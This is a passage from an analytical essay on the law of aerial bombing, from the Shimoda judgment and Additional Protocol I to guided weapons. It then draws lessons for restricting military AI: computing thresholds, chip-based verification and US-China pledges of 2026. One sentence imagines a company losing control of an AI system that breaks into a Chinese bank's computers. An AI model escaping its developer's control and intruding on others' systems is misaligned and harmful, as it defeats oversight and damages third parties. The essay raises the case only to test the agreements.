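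The drafters of the 1923 rules had meant to replace the test of whether a place was defended with the test of whether the target was a military objective. The court combined the two. It defined a defended city as one resisting an attempt by land forces to occupy it, so anti-aircraft guns and a garrison did not make Hiroshima "defended". Under the old test, a city lost its protection by trying to shoot down bombers. In an undefended city, the court held, airmen could attack only military objectives.

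The judges then considered a crew that aimed an atomic bomb only at a military target. They accepted that civilians near a target may die in a lawful attack. But they held that a bomb able to destroy all of Hiroshima, where some 330,000 civilians lived, had the same effect as blind bombing. Article 24 had left "indiscriminate" undefined, and the court chose the wider of its possible meanings, at least for this weapon.

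The court also rejected the argument, which Lord Cranborne had made in 1944, that total war turns cities into military targets. It held that schools, temples, hospitals and private houses could not be military objectives "however total the war may be". It thought that conventional area bombing might be lawful where arms factories and military installations stood close together behind strong defences, because the damage to other things would be small compared with the military gain. It found that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were not such places, but did not say whether Essen was.

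The plaintiffs still lost. According to the International Crimes Database's *Shimoda et al. v. the State*, the court held that individuals have no claim under international law unless a treaty gives them one, and that American immunity blocked a claim under national law. Japan had therefore not waived any claim that belonged to the plaintiffs.

The finding on customary law is the weakest step in the judgment. The court relied mainly on the opinions of jurists and on the fact that some countries had used the rules as a standard, although the practice of 1940–45 was evidence against the finding. Hanke supplies better evidence from the archives. A British planning paper said that the principles of Article 24 had "the warrant of international law". The Luftwaffe's instructions of 1939 included an almost literal translation of the League's rule against bombing civilians through negligence, although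 Germany had left the League. But Arthur Harris complained in 1936 that the Hague rules were not binding and that governments had "violently opposed" them. The evidence makes a reasonable case that the principles were customary law when the war began. It is less certain that they were still customary law when it ended, though governments that broke them nearly always claimed to be attacking military targets.

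### Additional Protocol I

The Protocol covers attacks on land targets from the air, the sea or the ground, so it has no separate code for aircraft. Its main tests are close to those in the 1923 rules.

| | Rules of 1923 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective | its destruction offers a "distinct military advantage", and it is on a list | it makes "an effective contribution to military action", and its destruction offers "a definite military advantage" at the time; no list |
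| Terror | no bombing for the purpose of terrorising civilians | no violence or threats with the "primary purpose" of spreading terror among civilians |
| Several targets in one city | no rule | attackers may not treat "clearly separated and distinct" objectives as a single one |
| Civilians near a target | no "indiscriminate bombardment" away from the front; a weighing of the danger near it | no attack expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage |
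| Reprisals against civilians | not mentioned | forbidden |

Because the definition no longer includes a list, a bridge that no army uses may not qualify as a military objective, while a school full of soldiers does. The ban on terror still depends on the attacker's purpose, and the word "primary" leaves much the same loophole as Chamberlain's "mere terrorism" did in 1939.

The rule about several targets in one city is a direct answer to area bombing. Under the Protocol, Sinclair could not have defended a raid on a whole town on the grounds that it contained twenty factories. An earlier Red Cross draft, quoted by von Bernstorff and Mensching, protected populated zones where the objectives were merely "at some distance from each other". The final wording gives an attacker more room to argue that two neighbouring factories and the street between them are one target.

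The Protocol also defines indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks by any method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. The night raid on the engine works, in which one bomb in twenty hit the target, would very probably be unlawful, even if the commander intended to hit only the works.

Even with an accurate weapon, the commander would have to weigh the expected deaths against the expected advantage. If the raid would stop production for a month, most officers would accept two expected deaths in the nearby houses and reject two thousand. They could reasonably disagree about figures in between, because the Protocol has no common measure for engines and lives. The test depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, not on the result. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and East Germany wanted to delete it from the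 draft. Critics feared that any formula for acceptable deaths would become permission to cause them.

Other provisions address problems that had helped undo the earlier rules. When several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least, the opposite of what Portal had recommended in 1940. Unlike the balloon declarations, the Protocol continues to bind its parties among themselves if a non-party joins the war. It also covers wars against "colonial domination", which interwar governments had taken care to leave out.

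Some pledges are still conditional. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it accepted the ban on reprisals on condition that its enemies would "scrupulously observe" the same rules, almost the words Roosevelt had used in 1939. It reserved the right to take reprisals for serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Britain and France also declared that the protocol's new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons.

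### The powers outside the Protocol

In 1993 Hanke thought that slow ratification was keeping the Protocol from having the importance it should. Britain, France and Japan have joined since then, and Russia and China were already parties. Of the six governments that drafted the 1923 rules, only the United States is not a party. It signed in 1977, but President Reagan decided ten years later not to seek ratification, mainly because he thought the Protocol favoured irregular fighters and liberation movements. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not parties either.

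Customary law binds all of these states to the core of the Protocol. They may not attack civilians or bomb indiscriminately, and they must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions to reduce that harm. The United States accepts these duties. HPCR, a research programme at Harvard University, worked with an international group of experts for six years and in 2009 published a manual that restates the existing law on air and missile warfare. The manual is a useful guide for commanders, but it does not bind governments.

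The disagreements are mostly about how far the custom extends. The ban on reprisals is disputed. The United States also counts some economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, so it bombed oil tankers and stores of cash belonging to Islamic State. Many other governments think this makes the definition too broad, since almost any profitable industry helps to pay for a war.

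### Whether a failed rule can succeed later

Some recent writers on weapons law see this history as a reason to regulate weapons early, even if the first attempt fails. They think governments build law in stages, from precedents and analogies. Their clearest example is the 1868 agreement against explosive bullets, which helped governments argue in 1899 for a ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets. Britain resisted the ban but accepted it in 1907. Similarly, the League's condemnations, the pledges of 1939, the Shimoda judgment and finally the Protocol all drew on the 1923 bombing rules. These writers would count a rule as a success if later lawmakers could build on it, even if it saved no one at the time.

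Other legal scholars think the approach governments inherited from 1923 was harmful, because it has excused civilian deaths for a century by judging airmen by what they aimed at instead of what their bombs were likely to do. In 1925 an American officer, Elbridge Colby, argued that if 5 per cent of an airman's bombs could destroy a military objective, the law should not forbid the attack just because the other 95 per cent would land elsewhere. These scholars also point to the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 people. The military's explanation included the lack of a visible red cross or crescent on the building, which recalls the duty that Article 25 placed on the defenders. For these critics, success would mean fewer civilian deaths and holding attackers responsible for the deaths they could foresee.

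The two groups measure different things, so both can be right about the same rule. The claim of inheritance is plausible because the Protocol's wording is so similar to that of the 1923 rules. But Hanke notes that one standard commentary on the Protocol gives those rules only a brief paragraph and another ignores them, which suggests that their influence was indirect. Governments might also have written something like the Protocol without them, after the bombing of the Second World War and Vietnam. The argument for early regulation would be stronger if its supporters could say what would count as a rule with no lasting value.

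The critics' objections fit the 1923 rules better than the 1977 Protocol. Colby's defence fails under the Protocol, which makes foreseeable harm a separate test. The critics' complaint about accountability is harder to answer, because the attacker still judges first what harm is excessive and seldom has to defend that judgement in court. A partial exception came in March 2024, when the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Sergei Kobylash, the commander of Russia's long-range aviation, over missile attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply. The charges include causing excessive harm to civilians, which Göring was never charged with.

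### Better weapons or better law

The Korean War is a useful test of the principle against attacking civilians, because the principle was still in place and the Americans flew much the same bombers as in 1945. According to *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* (2014), General Emmett O'Donnell proposed burning five North Korean industrial cities in July 1950. General Douglas MacArthur, the supreme commander, refused, but allowed attacks on military targets in those cities. In November, when Chinese troops entered the war, he approved the burning of cities. American officials still said they were bombing only military targets, but they stretched the term to cover much of what the enemy might use. The principle affected how they justified the raids but did little to protect Koreans once the war went badly.

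Greater accuracy has reduced the number of bombs needed to hit a target. At the American standard of late 1944, about one bomb in 14 would have hit the engine works in clear weather. A commander who wanted a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit would have had to drop about 31 bombs, since 1 − (13/14)³¹ is roughly 0.9. Through cloud, with one hit in 140, he would have needed about 320. One guided bomb that normally lands within ten metres of its aiming point can now achieve the same result, with far less danger to the surrounding streets.

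The dates also suggest that new weapons did more than law to reduce area bombing. From 1965 American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam without bringing it down. In May 1972 a small force with laser-guided bombs collapsed one of its spans. The Protocol's ban on area bombing came five years later, when the leading air forces had less use for the method. This fits Royse's claim that governments give up what their armed forces can do without.

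But accuracy does not make anyone want to spare civilians. Bomber Command kept attacking cities in late 1944, after it had learned to hit railway yards. Russia, a party to the Protocol, has used guided missiles against Ukrainian cities. The United States is not a party, yet it avoided area attacks on Baghdad in the 1991 Gulf War, even though fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles its aircraft used were guided. Membership of the treaty therefore does not reliably predict conduct, much as Legro found for the norms of 1939.

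More accurate weapons probably explain most of the decline in area bombing by Western air forces, because they made restraint possible with little loss of military effectiveness. Law has had more influence on how those forces use such weapons. Many now have lawyers who review targets, and officers who estimate civilian deaths before a strike and may cancel it if the estimate is too high.

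## How far the case applies to general-purpose AI

Arms control researchers have used the history of bombing to judge whether governments could restrict the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent ones on land mines. They counted the attempts to restrict the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships among the failures. They thought a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible, but that governments might be able to prohibit particular uses.

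AI is a general-purpose technology, with many civilian and military uses throughout the economy. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They wrote that banning AI would be like nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". AI also has no agreed definition, so "no AI" would be a much vaguer rule than "no gas".

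### Lessons from the bombing case

Lamberth and Scharre explain the record by whether governments wanted a limit and whether they could make it work. Governments are more likely to want a limit if a weapon is horrible and less likely if it is useful. A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, forces are able to comply, each side can check on the other, and few countries have to agree. Bombing did badly on most of these counts. Air forces valued it highly, the pledges of 1939 did not define a military objective, and crews at night could seldom hit one. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, legal scholars whose work Lamberth and Scharre build on, also think a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor, which is close to what Royse wrote in 1928.

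Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Gas and bombing in the Second World War fit this pattern. Their more recent examples, the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, are less convincing, because the United States, Russia and China never joined either. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the land-mine ban, even though it was as simple as before, because they feared a Russian attack and mines had become more useful to them.

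They also conclude that a rule is hard to maintain if forces can easily break it by accident. Their example is the stray raid on London in August 1940, after which they think restraint collapsed. Accidents did endanger the pledges, but Britain had already widened its bombing orders in May because it was losing the war. The distinction matters for AI because a hotline can help to explain an accident but will do little once a government decides that restraint has become too dangerous.

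Lamberth and Scharre think governments comply mainly because they fear retaliation. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. His finding is better evidence than their own example, Hitler's early restraint towards British cities, which probably owed more to the order in which he planned to fight. They also think the legal status of an agreement makes little difference, much as Legro found for the norms of 1939.

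The recommendation to limit specific uses of AI seems to conflict with the finding that rules permitting some uses of a weapon and forbidding others have tended to fail. The two are compatible if governments choose a narrow use and ban it completely. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon is almost as simple as "no gas", whereas a rule that AI systems may attack only military objectives would revive most of the arguments of 1923.

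The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to restrict AI. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, so the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. Article 22 of the 1923 rules depended instead on the purpose of a raid, which an air force could hide in its orders. An army that wants a blinding laser has to develop, test and issue one, which leaves more evidence. But few armies wanted such lasers, so the precedent may not apply to AI systems that commanders find useful.

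### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more exact way to compare technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They start from the problem that a government wants inspections to show enough to be sure its rival is complying, while the rival does not want to expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Governments rejected limits on rifles in 1899 partly for this reason.

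Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology make this difficulty better or worse:

- Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine each site more closely.
- Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in armed forces and the civilian economy. If it is in use everywhere, inspectors have to visit more places and will see more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

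If military use is easy to tell from civilian use, inspectors need to see little, and an agreement is possible even for a widespread technology. If the two uses look alike but the technology is confined to a few sites, governments may accept close inspection of those sites. Uranium enrichment is an example, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but few plants have them. Agreement is least likely when the two uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

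| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Place in the civilian economy |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | easy | none |
| Large aircraft, 1932 | hard, because an airliner could carry bombs | small but growing |
| AI models today | very hard, because the same model can do both | very large |
| Advanced AI chips today | hard, although big data centres are visible | large, but few firms can make the chips |

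These ratings are rough, but they help explain why the powers could limit battleships but not aircraft. They also suggest that limiting aircraft might have been possible. There were few large airliners in 1932, and governments knew which airfields they used, so the French plan to put them under international ownership was at least practicable.

AI models are harder to restrict than 1930s aircraft by both measures. A hospital can use a language model to summarise patients' records, and an intelligence agency can use the same model to summarise intercepted messages. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would have to read what each of them typed, and neither would allow it. Regulating chips is more promising, because they are physical objects and advanced models need large numbers of them.

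### Converting airliners and adapting models

Turning an airliner into a bomber took time and equipment, and people at the airfield could see the work. Adapting an AI model for military use may require only new instructions and access to different data. A developer can also train an existing model further on military examples, which takes much less computing power than the original training.

Some military uses are harder. A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself needs sensors, a link between its software and its weapon, and extensive testing, and a general-purpose language model supplies none of these. General-purpose AI is therefore easiest to convert to work that soldiers do at a computer, such as planning, intelligence analysis and breaking into networks. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used for cyberattacks,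 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A ban on military AI would raise the same worry that airliners raised at Geneva. If two governments scrapped their military systems, the one with the stronger AI industry could rebuild sooner.

### Weight ceilings and computing thresholds

In 1932 France proposed to restrict aircraft above a certain weight. Some governments now use a similar measure for AI, the amount of computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and gives its developer extra duties. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use.

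A computing threshold shares the main advantage of a weight limit, which is that officials can apply it without knowing what the owner intends. It also shares a weakness, since an owner could fit a stronger engine to an aeroplane after inspection, and a developer can improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

Better methods also make a fixed threshold less meaningful over time. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If a model needs C₀ operations now, a model of the same ability will need C operations after t months, where

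C = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. If the requirement halves every eight months, an equally capable model would need only 10²⁵ after about 27 months (8 × log₂10), and could then escape the presumption. The halving time is uncertain, and the same researchers gave a range of five to fourteen months, so this could take anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years.

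Computing thresholds for AI have one advantage over a weight ceiling for aircraft. The ceiling would have missed small aeroplanes with incendiary bombs from the start, whereas new AI abilities have mostly appeared first in models that took a great deal of computing power to train. A threshold can therefore give governments some warning of a dangerous ability, although it will not keep that ability out of smaller models for long.

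### Seeing a breach

Survivors of an air raid could count the craters and collect the fragments, as officials did at Freiburg, so the arguments in 1940 were mostly about what the attacker had meant to hit.

A breach of a promise about AI may leave much less evidence. If software selects a building and a missile destroys it, the ruins look the same as if an officer had chosen the target. In a cyberattack, even the attacker's nationality may be uncertain. Investigators might find signs that the attacker used a Chinese model, but that would not show that China was responsible if anyone could download the model.

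Reprisals are a poor way to enforce restrictions on AI because breaches can be hard to detect. A government cannot punish a breach it does not detect, and if it wrongly suspects one, it may abandon its pledge while the other side is still keeping its own. The pledges of 1939 were also vulnerable to mistaken suspicion, but no government could bomb a city in secret.

### The American and Chinese promises of 2026

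The United States and China took first steps towards managing these risks in 2026. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. According to the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly the same, but it gives the date of the next round of talks as "in November 2026", where the American text has "by November 2026".

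The two texts use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial for a dialogue but would matter in a treaty, because a rule about superintelligence could easily leave out the simpler software that guides a drone.

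Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company lost control of an AI system during a test and the system broke into computers at a Chinese bank, the September texts would not settle whether Washington had to report it, or how soon. They also do not settle whether Washington would have to report the loss of control if the company stopped the system before it reached China.

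The two governments also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report on the summit, published by Fortune (2026), says that it produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the working-level contacts worthwhile.

During the war, the Allied commander's message about the gas leak at Anzio worked because both sides wanted to avoid a gas war. After Freiburg the German government lied, and it could have lied over a hotline too. These two cases suggest that the new channel will be most useful if both governments want to keep an incident from spreading and neither has much to gain by hiding the cause.

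In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

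Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne, which carried a Reuters report of the interview, quotes him putting this in several ways:

| Bessent's words | What they would require |
|---|---|
| humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | a person involved in every decision, however small |
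| the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | a person involved in major actions only |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | a person involved at the start of a major operation |

Suppose a general approves an air campaign, and over the next week an AI system picks a thousand targets and sends drones to attack them without further approval. This would break the first version of the promise. It would satisfy the third, because a human launched the operation. Whether it breaks the second depends on what counts as the "major military action", the whole campaign or each attack.

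The word "involved" is just as vague. An officer who has to approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each. The officer is involved in every decision but is unlikely to notice that one of the targets is a school.

The official Chinese accounts of the meeting are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's view that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), a longer account in Chinese, Trump names superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither account mentions military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the leaders' differences and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.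 At the end of November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Xi and President Joe Biden had made a clearer promise in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise covers one weapon and one decision, so it leaves fewer questions about degree. It is also easy to keep, since no leader has much reason to give that decision to a machine.

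The promise of November 2026 may be similarly easy to keep for now, because most commanders want to control their own forces, but it will be harder to keep where speed matters. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Any workable rule would probably have to allow such defences. But an exception for defence would let armed forces keep and improve software that fires by itself, much as the police exception of 1933 would have let Britain keep its bombers.

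The pledges of 1939 had weaknesses, but they were in writing, and Britain and France backed theirs with orders to commanders. Bessent's account mentions no orders and no condition that would release either side. If one army believed that the other had handed its decisions to faster machines, it would have a strong reason to do the same.

### Proposals for verification

Lamberth and Scharre suggest three ways to check compliance with limits on military AI. Inspectors could examine the systems, or governments could restrict computing hardware or regulate features that outsiders can observe.

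Direct inspection would show the most, but governments would resist it because the software that reveals whether a drone can attack by itself may also reveal how to defeat the drone. A government could also change the software after the inspectors left, much more quickly than it could change an aircraft's engine.

Rules about visible features avoid some of this. Governments might limit drones' size, weight or payload, or forbid certain behaviour, without inspecting their software. Such limits would work best for large machines that can be counted, like the aircraft carriers in the Washington treaty. They would not distinguish a drone under human control from one that looks the same but chooses its own targets, and they would do nothing to restrict AI that plans operations in an office.

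Yonadav Shavit proposed a hardware scheme for monitoring large AI training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in data centres would regularly record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and their owner would keep a history of each large run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their records matched the declared history. They would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

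Sampling makes such a scheme less burdensome than it sounds. If a forbidden training run used a share f of a country's declared chips, inspectors who check n of them at random have a chance of about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of finding at least one that took part. If the run used 1 per cent of the chips, checking 300 gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. A run that used 0.1 per cent would need a sample of about 3,000. The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that the country has declared all its chips. The second assumption is the reason for tracking them from the factory.

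In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining several independent methods, so that a government would have to defeat all of them to cheat. These included security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, interviews, and protection for whistleblowers. Much of the equipment still had to be developed and tested. Whistleblowers are a useful addition because a hidden project needs skilled people, some of whom may object to it.

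These schemes are designed mainly for rules about training and running models at large scale, and they would not show whether an officer approved a particular attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) addresses that problem by proposing that armed forces record what a weapon's operator saw and did before each attack. The forces would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it. If someone later questioned an attack, the government would produce the record and inspectors would recompute the code, which would no longer match if the record had been altered.

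Geoffrey Mander's neutral commission of 1939 could have examined craters but not the orders behind them. A scheme like this would have given it evidence closer to those orders. But a record can show that an officer pressed a button without showing that the officer had time to think. A government at war might also refuse to produce the record, so the scheme would be most useful to a government that had kept its promise and wanted to prove it.

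### Where the analogy breaks down

The most obvious difference between software and aircraft is that software is easy to copy. Each bomber required months of work and tons of metal, so a treaty could limit the number and require owners to destroy the rest. An AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief can make a thousand copies while leaving the original in place. Limiting the number of models would be pointless because inspectors cannot confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file, as they could watch it scrap a battleship.

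Many developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. With a gap that small, an agreement covering only the companies with the most advanced closed models would give governments some time to prepare defences, but would not keep the same abilities from other armies for long. Aircraft are too optimistic a guide on this point, because countries could not copy an air force as easily as they can download a model.

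The supply of computer chips makes the comparison less discouraging. Several countries could build good aircraft in the 1930s, and their firms sold engines abroad. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and all of them depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. The United States uses this concentration to limit China's access to chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened its rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad.

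However, a limit that one country imposes through a chokepoint differs from one that both countries have agreed to. The Treaty of Versailles also restricted one country and left its rivals free, and Germany evaded it. China has no comparable treaty to overturn, but it has the same incentive to escape the restriction. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to use the chokepoint as the basis for an agreement that binds both countries, though China would be unlikely to accept one that made the American lead permanent.

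The number of countries involved also makes AI easier to restrict than bombing was, at least for the most advanced models. The Geneva conference had to satisfy about sixty governments. Lamberth and Scharre point out that arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree. The United States and China could settle much between themselves today, although simpler military AI has already spread far beyond them.

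Private companies have a larger role than they did in the 1930s. Farman and Junkers were private firms too, but once an air force had bought their aircraft, it could use them as it liked. A company that runs its AI model on its own computers and sells access over the internet can set conditions, keep records of how customers use it and cut them off. An agreement could draw on those records as evidence, a source the League never had. But the governments that agreed to warn each other about incidents will often depend on companies to learn of them, and companies may prefer to keep their failures quiet. An army can also avoid a company's supervision by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines.
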